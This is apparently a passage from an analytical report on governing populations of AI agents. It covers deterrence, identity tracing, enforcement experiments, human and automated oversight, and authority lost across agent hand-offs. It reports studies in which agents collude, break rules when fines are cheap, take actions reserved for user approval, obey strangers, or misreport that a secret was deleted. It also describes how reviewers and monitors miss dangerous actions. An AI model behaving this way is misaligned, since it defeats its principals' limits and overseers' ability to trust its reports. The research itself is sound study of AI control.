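Moltbook also shows how hard it is to tell whether agents have changed or different agents have arrived. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that positive sentiment fell by 43% in the first three days. The same agents may have become more negative, or newcomers may have been more negative from the start. Turnover was high, as 75.4% of the agents that at first looked autonomous later disappeared from Li's data.

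Replacement alone could explain the decline in the camera marketplace. Suppose that in January, 900 agents mention defects in 99% of their listings and 100 agents do so in 60%, for an average of about 95%. By June, operators have replaced 500 of the more honest agents with copies of the less honest ones, perhaps because those sell more. The average is now about 76%, although no agent has changed its behaviour. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves a general version of this point for agents that copy themselves. Selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorised copying above a certified limit even if each agent's own rate stays fixed.

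Replacement can also undo drift. A fresh copy of the original agent, with an empty memory, has none of the habits its predecessor picked up. But a copy of the current agent inherits its notes and tools, including the bad ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that dangerous capabilities tend to persist in such a lineage, because selection favours more capable agents and gives no advantage to those that lose an ability.

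Updating the underlying model replaces every member of a group of agents at once. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found large differences between models, so a routine update might change a group's norms more than months of discussion would. Unlike gradual drift, an update has a known date, so an operator can test the group just before and after it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Wang and colleagues propose outside checks on the data agents learn from, periodic resets to a safe earlier version, more variety in what agents produce and read, and the deletion of old or unsafe memories. They tested none of these. Other researchers have tested related measures, but mostly on single models or agents, and they often measured accuracy instead of safety.

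| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Outside checks on training data | Tested for accuracy, with large gains in some cases |
| Resets to an earlier version | Only proposed, though researchers have tested stopping early for accuracy |
| Pruning unsafe memories | Only proposed, though more cautious use of memories has reduced harm |
| Fresh human data | Tested for accuracy, with mixed results |
| More random variation in agents' output | Only proposed |

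An outside check can stop a model from deteriorating as it trains on its own output, but according to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), the model eventually converges on the checker's knowledge. If the same holds for values, a group of agents that relies on one checker would come to share that checker's mistakes. Whoever chooses the checker would then have a lot of influence over the group's values.

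Agents can also do some checking themselves. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69% of the time.

An agent is easiest to reset when only its memory has changed. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had fixed weights, so deleting their notes would return them to their original state, but it would also erase everything useful they had learned. If an agent has been retrained, the operator needs a saved copy of the earlier model to reset it. Resetting one agent may not help if its neighbours have also changed, because it can pick up the same norms from them again.

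Stopping self-training in time may avoid the need for a reset. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on its own mathematics problems for 15 rounds. Its accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline clearly in round 9. A measure of how much new information each round contained had already fallen to zero in round 3, so it could have served as a warning. Nobody has shown that it would also predict a decline in safety.

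For agents with memories, the easiest safeguard is to change their instructions. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references and to decide for itself in each case. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the 0.6% before the agent had any notes. Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside the other notes, which made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. An operator that earns money from completed tasks would be tempted to delete those examples.

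The evidence is divided on whether fresh human data limits the damage from repeated retraining. *NOVA* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that keeping real data alongside a model's own output reduces the damage. But in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), adding 5% of fresh, verified data didn't stop the decline of a model that trained on its own programs. The right amount probably depends on the task. Extra safety training after retraining has also had limited success. When Shao and colleagues tried it on one retrained model, the share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

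None of these tests shows whether a repair lasts. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when a repaired agent starts learning again. The customer-service agent would be a good test case. Its operator could delete the memory that linked refunds to high ratings, but if customers kept giving high ratings for refunds, the agent would probably relearn the link. A lasting repair would have to change how the agent is rated, for example by also counting the judgement of whoever pays for the refunds.

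## Do rules and penalties bind agents that can be copied or replaced?

A penalty *S*, imposed with probability *p*, deters an agent if the expected penalty *pS* is at least as large as the gain *G* from breaking the rule (*pS* ≥ *G*). Suppose a seller's agent in the camera marketplace gains 10 by hiding a defect, inspectors detect one case in ten, and the penalty is 200. The expected penalty is then 20, so the agent does better by disclosing the defect.

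The sum changes if the penalty falls only on the agent's account and its operator can register a new agent for 30. An operator facing a penalty of 200 will abandon the old agent and pay 30 instead. The expected loss is now only 3, and hiding defects pays again. A penalty of 2,000 would work no better, because the operator would still walk away for 30. If *R* is the cost of replacing an agent, the condition becomes

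*p* × min(*S*, *R*) ≥ *G*

With these numbers, a new identity would have to cost at least 100 before any penalty on the agent could deter.

The penalty deters cheating again if the operator has to pay the 200, since replacing the agent doesn't cancel the debt. But inspectors have to find the operator. If they can trace a share *t* of the agents they catch, and the other operators lose only the 30, the expected loss is 0.1 × [200*t* + 30(1 − *t*)], which reaches 10 when *t* is about 41%. A marketplace that can trace most agents can therefore deter cheating even if replacement is cheap, while one that can trace hardly any has to make replacement expensive.

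### Tracing an agent to its operator

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine how tracing an action to a particular AI agent could fail. A man's AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet, and he accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent authorised the connection.

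Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. "Thin" identity links each action to a person who can answer for it. "Thick" identity separates the AI actors into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. Fining operators requires only thin identity. Arbel and his co-authors think such fines won't be enough once agents run for long periods with little supervision, because operators can't prevent misconduct they don't know about.

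Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people own and AIs run. Its every action must carry a digital certificate that leads back to the owners. The AIs in charge would guard the certificate, because without it they could lose the money and computing power they need for their goals. Badly run A-corps would eventually go bankrupt. The ones that survived would have consistent goals and would respond to fines. But this could take a long time, and a company can do a lot of harm before it goes bankrupt.

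Tracing also has to reveal when many agents have the same operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Sybil attack, in which an agent registers many identities and uses them to build its own reputation. The proposed defence ties every identity to a verified person or organisation and lets other agents see which identities belong to the same one.

Existing registries are far from this. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the proposed standard ERC-8004 has been running on Ethereum, a public blockchain, since January 2026. Agents can use it to register identities, collect feedback and request independent checks of their work. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record is enough to fabricate a reputation, for $0.0027 to $0.055 depending on the blockchain. If a new reputation costs 5.5 cents, the threat of losing one can't deter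 a fraud worth more than that, even if every fraud is detected.

Online services sometimes use biometrics or social connections to check that each user is a unique person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that these checks don't work for agents, which operators can duplicate at almost no cost. It suggests model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits as possible substitutes.

A fingerprint or other record of which model an agent runs on could show that forty new sellers use the same model as one the marketplace expelled last week. But it wouldn't prove that they have the same operator, because thousands of honest operators may use that model too. Such records are probably more useful for finding every agent that shares a fault, so operators can fix them all.

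Tracing agents to their users reduces privacy. An agent that looks for a divorce lawyer reveals a lot about its user if its identifier can be traced to her. A registry could keep names sealed until a court asks for them, and show other agents only whether two identities share an operator. Even then, a company that could link all of her agents could combine what each had revealed.

### Making a new identity expensive

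A marketplace that can't trace operators can ask them for a deposit. In the opening example, a deposit of 70 is just enough, because an operator whose agent gets caught loses the deposit and also has to pay 30 for a new agent.

If a penalty takes only part of a deposit, the deposit has to be larger to deter cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agent economies, assumes that the system catches cheating 80.5% of the time and then confiscates about a third of the deposit. A cheating agent therefore loses, on average, about 27% of its deposit, so the deposit has to be about 3.8 times the profit from cheating. If the system caught only one case in ten, the deposit would have to be about 30 times the profit.

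*AgentCity* would also make each identity lock up 10% of the job's value, so ten fake identities would tie up as much money as the job is worth.

The time a new identity needs to become established can also serve as a deposit. Under the rules in *Internet 3.0* (2025), new identities start with little influence on an agent ranking and gain more over time, unless their operators post a deposit or provide stronger verification. If a new selling agent earned 7 a week less than an established one for its first ten weeks, replacing the established agent would cost its operator an extra 70 in lost earnings.

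Honest newcomers also bear these costs, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Established sellers benefit from the barrier, so they may push for larger deposits than are needed to deter cheating.

*AgentValve* limits what a fake identity can gain. Honest agents set how much they will risk on the accounts they deal with. If they will risk 500 in total on a group of accounts, the group can add a thousand fake members and still get no more than 500. But an honest newcomer that nobody trusts yet would also have little access.

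Reputation works like a deposit if it takes a long time to earn, but its effect also depends on how quickly a bad record lowers it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) compared several rules in a simulated marketplace where some complaints were false, so a merchant could receive a few without losing reputation. A language-model merchant instructed to lie just enough to stay within this tolerance lied far more. Under a rule that lowered its reputation for every excess complaint, consumer harm was between 0.24 and 0.35 on the paper's scale. Harm was between 0.52 and 0.71 under a rule that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold, because the merchant could keep selling between those times.

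### Agents that ignore penalties and agents that calculate them

Deterrence requires that whoever decides what an agent does will respond to penalties. This is reasonable to expect of operators, but less so of agents.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version of Emergence World and added enforcement. All ten agents ran on a Grok model. In the first version, the software upheld correct reports of crime at rates taken from Australian police figures, such as 30% for a punch. In the second, a signed record of every action proved any report of a real crime. When agents could report from anywhere in town, the software upheld 42% of reports in the first version and 92% in the second. Over five runs, agents committed 154 crimes in the first version and 118 in the second.

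The agents' instructions also said that the record would always prove a reported crime, so this announcement may have caused part of the difference.

Penalties had little effect on the main offender. Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

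Part of the explanation may be that agents still gained more from crime than they could expect to lose. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if the crime was reported and proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Even if every report were proven, agents would have had to report at least 38% of crimes to offset the gain from intimidation.

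But Anchor doesn't seem to have been weighing gains against penalties. Crime did not clearly fall when the researchers removed the benefits of influence, and in its reasoning Anchor treated reports as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. Its operator could probably have stopped most of the crime by rewriting its profile, which is a good reason to aim penalties at operators.

Other agents are too ready to weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, which was $2,400 more than the cheapest without one. When told that a state regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the models complied every time. When also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, seven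 of the twelve complied less often than before, and Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%.

The models that changed their behaviour were applying the deterrence condition correctly. The fine only equalled the saving, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average unless detection was certain. People sometimes react the same way. Okamoto and colleagues compare their result with a study of daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price for coming late.

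A weak penalty can therefore be worse than none. The models also differ a lot, since five complied every time, with or without the fine. An operator that changes models may find that the new model treats the fine as the price of breaking a rule the old model followed.

### Refusing the action

Some rules can work without penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also ran towns in which the software blocked every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or burn down a building. Over eight runs it blocked 124 attempts, and no crimes took place. Copying or replacing agents doesn't weaken this kind of rule, because the software blocks these actions whichever agent attempts them.

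But designers have to anticipate the harmful actions. In one run that allowed a limited amount of intimidation, agents used up the allowance and moved on to punching. It's also much easier for software to recognise a punch in a simulated town than a misleading description of a camera.

A marketplace can sometimes avoid judging the description by holding the buyer's payment until she confirms that the camera works. A seller then gains nothing by sending a broken one and disappearing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an experiment with 18 trading agents that supports this approach. A mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly penalties or a court that checked complaints against a public record. The buyer could also cheat by falsely denying that the camera works, so some disputes would still need a judge.

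### A written ban and an enforced one

The best direct test of penalties in a market is the governance-graph experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Two firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as total output rose (Cournot competition). The firms could collude without communicating if each specialised in a different product.

The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible combinations, including each model with itself, and ran each pairing 15 times under three regimes. Under the first, nothing restrained the firms. Under the second, the firms' instructions included a constitution that prohibited collusion. Under the third, a program enforced a governance graph, and firms that kept colluding received a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and in the worst cases a suspension.

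| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. But the threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself, because the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total.

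The experiment measured the structure of the market, not how well it served buyers. The collusion score combined specialisation and concentration, and the monitoring program checked for both. Firms might have learned to avoid the patterns that led to fines while still keeping prices high. Profits fell by about 16%, but fines account for some of that, so the fall doesn't prove that buyers paid less.

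Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover. The written ban never changed, so some of the improvement might have come from these notices.

The most important limitation for replaceable agents is that neither firm could leave and come back under another name. Enforcement would probably work less well if a suspended firm could return the next day as a new one.

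### Sharing a fishery

Earlier experiments tested whether agents could keep order without penalties. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the agents take 60 tons in total, the lake recovers only to 80, and if they try to take 60 every month, they empty it in the third month. Two other versions replaced the fish, one with pasture and the other with clean water.

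Agents could discuss their catches but could not punish one another. Most of the fifteen models used up the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. These models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

Piatti and colleagues also had a newcomer join four established GPT-4o agents. The newcomer's only goal was its own profit, and it had no information about the group's past. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell to 33%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. A replacement agent may likewise arrive with no information about what the group has agreed.

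In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm's 2026 successor to GovSim, agents could pass laws, including fines and exile. The gain in survival that Rehm found when fish were plentiful is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

His results also show that a penalty can fail because agents are unwilling to use it. In one version, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. Across all versions, agents often proposed expelling a member, but they passed only 1.6% of these proposals when a preview named who would go. When Rehm showed voters one such law in different forms, they approved it 8% of the time if the preview named the victim and 55% of the time if the removal would happen later.

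If agents have to vote on each use of a penalty, the chance that anyone is penalised may be close to zero, however severe the penalty is. Agents are more willing to approve a penalty in advance, but they may not realise whom it will affect.

Both fishery simulations tested only whether the agents kept order among themselves, since nobody outside the group depended on the fish. Agents that shared a real fishery perfectly could still overcharge their customers.

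### Borrowed forms of government

Researchers have also studied which forms of government suit agents. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) presented SocialSystemArena, which turns seven historical governments into ways of organising a team of agents. In the team based on China's Tang dynasty, a reviewer could send plans back for revision. In the one based on Japan's Edo period, four units worked in parallel without consulting one another.

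The teams did 23 office tasks, such as managing calendars and drafting emails. The Tang team scored highest of the seven on MiniMax M2.5 (88%) and lowest on Gemini 2.5 Flash (27%), where the Edo team scored 88%. On Kimi K2.5, the Tang reviewer rejected so many plans that 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved any.

The choice of government mattered much less on a second set of 104 longer tasks. The gap between the best and worst governments shrank from about 60 percentage points to about 10. Fei and colleagues apparently ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

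Task success measures only how well the agents served the person who set the task. The agents had nothing to gain by disobeying and faced no penalties, so the experiment is mainly about how to organise a willing team.

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) gave its agents more reason to misbehave. Seventeen agents played citizens, legislators, a prime minister, the media and a mediator over ten legislative sessions. They had traumatic memories and hidden agendas, and faced a 40% budget shortfall and later a water shortage. A program searched their speech and writing for signs of power-seeking, such as proposals to exclude the opposition from a debate.

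| | Minimal rules | Charter | Charter and mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Change in citizens' welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The citizens were agents too, so their welfare is a score inside the simulation, and the experiment didn't measure service to people.

The charter was a set of written principles in the agents' instructions, without penalties. It seems to have worked here, while the written ban on collusion failed. The difference may come from what the researchers measured. Srinivasan and Patapati told agents to protect minorities and put public welfare first, then counted phrases that suggested the opposite. An agent can change its language without giving anything up, but a firm loses profit when it stops colluding.

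### When penalties protect a bad rule

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that institutions in agent societies have to make sanctions interpretable, proportional, legitimate and reversible, not simply add more punishment. They also recommend that researchers test different ways of enforcing rules and repairing damage.

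If a camera dealer's agent loses access to the marketplace, the dealer needs to know which listing broke which rule so he can correct the agent. Suspending 3,000 agents because they run on the same model as one that cheated would usually be disproportionate. If the dealer is penalized for a broken camera and it turns out the courier broke it, he should get his deposit and rating back. Fines are easy to reverse, but deleting an agent may not be, since its operator may have no copy of what it had learned.

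Penalties also give power to whoever imposes them. In another experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents from three organisations shared a town. One organisation hosted the town, kept the only record and judged every complaint. When the researchers programmed the host to cheat, one of its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints agents filed, but it upheld all 55 of its own false accusations and punished innocent agents.

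The researchers then had every organisation check each action for itself, and barred each one from judging its own agents. The same tricks produced no crimes or false convictions. Two of the researchers had designed the protocol behind the shared record, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so the experiment shows how the design is supposed to work but not how hard it would be to defeat.

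Even an honest and reliable system of penalties can support a harmful rule. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used a mathematical model of cultural evolution to show that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. For this to work, members have to punish both those who deviate and those who fail to punish.

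The cartel in the camera marketplace can last for this reason. Suppose a seller would gain 50 a week by charging less but lose 200 a week because the others would respond with false ratings, so it keeps its price high. It also posts false ratings about sellers who break ranks, because each takes effort worth 1 and refusing would bring false ratings on itself. The cartel meets the condition *pS* ≥ *G* as well as an honest market would, but buyers pay higher prices.

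## Can people oversee more agents than they can watch?

Penalties only work if somebody notices the violation, and checking for violations takes time. Suppose the camera marketplace has 1,000 agents, and each takes 200 consequential actions a day, such as accepting an offer or sending a payment. If a person needs two minutes to check an action, checking one day's 200,000 actions would take about 6,700 hours. The owner would need about 830 full-time reviewers, almost one for every agent.

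Checking a random 1% of the actions takes about eight people. If agents commit the same violation *n* times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for a violation repeated 100 times and 95% for one repeated 300 times. Since 300 violations are 0.15% of a day's actions, a small audit team can find even a fairly uncommon type of violation within a day.

Random checks help much less with rare acts that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes the only copy of the marketplace's sales records, there is a 99% chance that the deletion isn't in the sample, and even if it is, the check happens after the records are gone.

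### How closely people look

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of that assumption. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, and one permission prompt in each session was replaced with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

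If the marketplace's auditors were no better than that, a 1% sample would have only a 33% chance of exposing a violation repeated 300 times. They would probably do better, because finding violations would be their whole job, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task in a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

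But academic researchers have found similar lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

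In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Checking a marketplace payment should be quicker than checking a program, but if each check took 10.8 minutes, the marketplace would need 4,500 reviewers to cover every action.

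A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

People who review some of an agent's work carefully may approve other parts with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action, such as running commands, without a close look. Unclear approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and in 80, users had let the agent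 act without asking.

Asking people less often can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems, one that asks a person to review five actions a day and one that asks for review of 500. If one of the 500 actions is dangerous, and reviewers catch 17% of dangerous actions in their first 50 reviews and 5% after that, a reviewer who sees all 500 has about a 6% chance of stopping it. A reviewer who sees only five is more likely to stop it if the system includes it among those five more than about 36% of the time.

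The problem may also grow over the years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who mainly supervise automated work gradually lose the skills they need to do it. They recommend rotating reviewers, keeping them in practice and building pauses into the software. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so nobody knows how fast this happens with agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight can become a formality long before any failure reveals it. The marketplace's owner could find out sooner by planting known violations among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

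### Where to spend human attention

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can save reviewers' time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, major agent platforms have converged on the same basic procedure. The agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person the relevant information, and continues only after the person has recorded a decision.

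If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, the marketplace has 200 to approve each day. Four or five people could review them all at ten minutes each. With the eight auditors, that makes about a dozen staff instead of 830. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

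The difficulty is deciding in advance which actions are irreversible. Sending a customer's address to a courier looks routine, but nobody can take it back if it goes to the wrong company.

Some limits are built into an agent's environment and don't need a reviewer. An agent whose account holds 500 can't spend more than 500, however badly it behaves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that isolating an agent from everything it might damage is safe, but somebody has to configure the isolation again for each new ability.

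**Public logs.** A public log lets the people affected do some of the checking. The woman who bought the broken camera could look up whether the seller's agent had received a report of the fault before the sale. She has more reason to look than a hired auditor, and she knows what condition the camera arrived in. A fully public log would expose customers' private affairs, so the marketplace might show each customer her own transactions and let independent auditors see the rest.

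**Authority to halt.** If the agents work around the clock, they take about 140 actions a minute. If a halt takes an hour to authorise, they would take another 8,300 actions in the meantime. It is therefore safer for software to pause the agents automatically when, say, refunds reach twice their usual rate, and for a person to decide whether to restart them. That person shouldn't need permission from anyone who loses money while the agents are idle. The owner also has to decide in advance what happens to half-finished deals, or people will hesitate to stop the agents.

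**Automated review.** Software can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

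### Who checks the automated reviewer?

A reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands misses about one in nine. In Anthropic's study, adding a person would have helped very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, so people and software tended to miss the same commands.

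A second automated reviewer raises the same problem. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of violations that two reviewers miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share that both miss:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of violations get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, about 4% do. If the correlation is 1, the full 10% do, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

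Copies of the same model tend to share mistakes, but models from different developers also make similar ones, for reasons researchers understand less well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved.

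Choosing reviewers from different model families helps only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly. A less accurate partner can cancel out the benefit of using a different family, because each model's own error rate also matters. Larger panels have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together provide about as much independent information as two.

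An auditor can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. For example, the auditor can ask both reviewers whether a complaint arrived before the deadline, and separately whether it arrived after. If both answer yes to both questions, they share a mistake. But reviewers that consistently give the same wrong answer pass this test.

Adding more models to check the checkers still leaves the last one unchecked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that at least one step has to check against an independent source. In the marketplace, that could be a bank record, a courier's delivery scan or an inspection of the camera itself. People should also audit a random sample of what the automated reviewer approves, and pay outsiders to test it. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to test an automated reviewer, whose miss rate on Apollo's simulated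 attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

Operators have a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer, because every blocked action slows down work. Audit results should therefore also go to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an insurer.

### How a limit gets lost in three hand-offs

Agents often pass work to other agents, and a person's instructions can change on the way. Suppose a camera dealer asks his assistant agent to prepare the week's refunds but not to pay any until he has approved the list. The assistant asks a coordinating agent to "process this week's refunds, which the dealer would like to look over". The coordinator sends a list of forty buyers to an accounts agent and mentions that the dealer is reviewing it. The accounts agent asks a payment agent to send forty refunds today, and the payment agent sends them.

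The first hand-off in this chain turned a condition into a preference, the second made it sound like a formality, and the third left it out, though no agent lied or refused an order.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents took actions that the user had reserved for later approval, using 600 office tasks in which nobody tried to trick the agents. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When supervising agents delegated the work, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also finished more tasks, so an operator that measures only completed work would prefer them.

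Xu and colleagues found that more than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first hand-off. The simplest model of such losses instead assumes that every hand-off is equally risky, so if each loses 3% of what the user intended, three lose about 9% and five about 14%. In the study, deeper hierarchies mostly gave agents more opportunities to act on a loss that had already happened. An operator with little time should therefore check the first hand-off.

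Testing each model alone would not reveal the problem. Hierarchies of only GPT-5.6 Sol agents took reserved actions in 1% of tasks, although they often lost the user's limit as work passed down the hierarchy. When a Sol agent led GPT-5.4 Nano agents, the hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks. Companies have a financial reason to choose this mixed arrangement because Nano agents are cheaper.

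Each hand-off needs a record of authority to prevent such losses. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify four things the record must contain, shown in the middle four rows of this table. The items in the first and last rows are needed to hold someone accountable.

| What the record contains | The dealer's refunds |
|---|---|
| The original request and who made it | The dealer's own words |
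| Whether the agent must stop | Yes, no payments yet |
| The condition still unmet | The dealer hasn't approved the list |
| Who can lift the limit | Only the dealer |
| What the agent may do meanwhile | Save the list and ask him |
| Any later decision | Who approved what, and when |

Sun and colleagues tested the four items on hand-off notes that had mostly lost their force. Agents that received the damaged notes took a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored all four items. Leaving out only the stop instruction raised it to 7%, while leaving out any one of the others kept it at zero. The other items are still useful, since an agent that stops without knowing whom to ask may leave forty buyers waiting for their money.

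A digital signature can prove who sent a note and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't replace this content. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) warns that an agent can sign a note that has already lost a requirement.

Where the operator keeps the record also matters. Xu and colleagues tried storing the user's limits outside the chain and comparing every action with them. Unauthorised actions fell with every set of models, and the share of tasks completed fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. They also had agents pass a list of permissions down the chain, which each agent could narrow but not widen. This stopped the unauthorised actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the steps the tasks required.

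### Whose instructions count

A record of authority is useful only if agents can tell who has authority. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail.

The agents often misjudged whose requests they should follow. They complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, provided the requests didn't look harmful, and one gave a stranger details of 124 emails. The same agent agreed to delete a stranger's secret. It wiped its owner's email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. So logs should come from the systems that carry out actions, not from the agents' own reports.

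Shapira and colleagues think the agents lacked a reliable picture of whom they served and who else their actions affected. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken most recently. This is also a problem for law-following agents, because whether an action is legal often depends on who asked for it. Since a language model receives instructions and other text in the same form, the researchers doubt that it can reliably verify authority by itself. A separate system would have to check the requester's authority before letting a request through.

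Agents were also unreliable as checks on one another. Two agents correctly rejected a message from someone posing as their owner, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. But both had relied on the same account to identify their owner, so their agreement added little. In a more encouraging case, one agent warned another about a suspicious request, and the second became more cautious.

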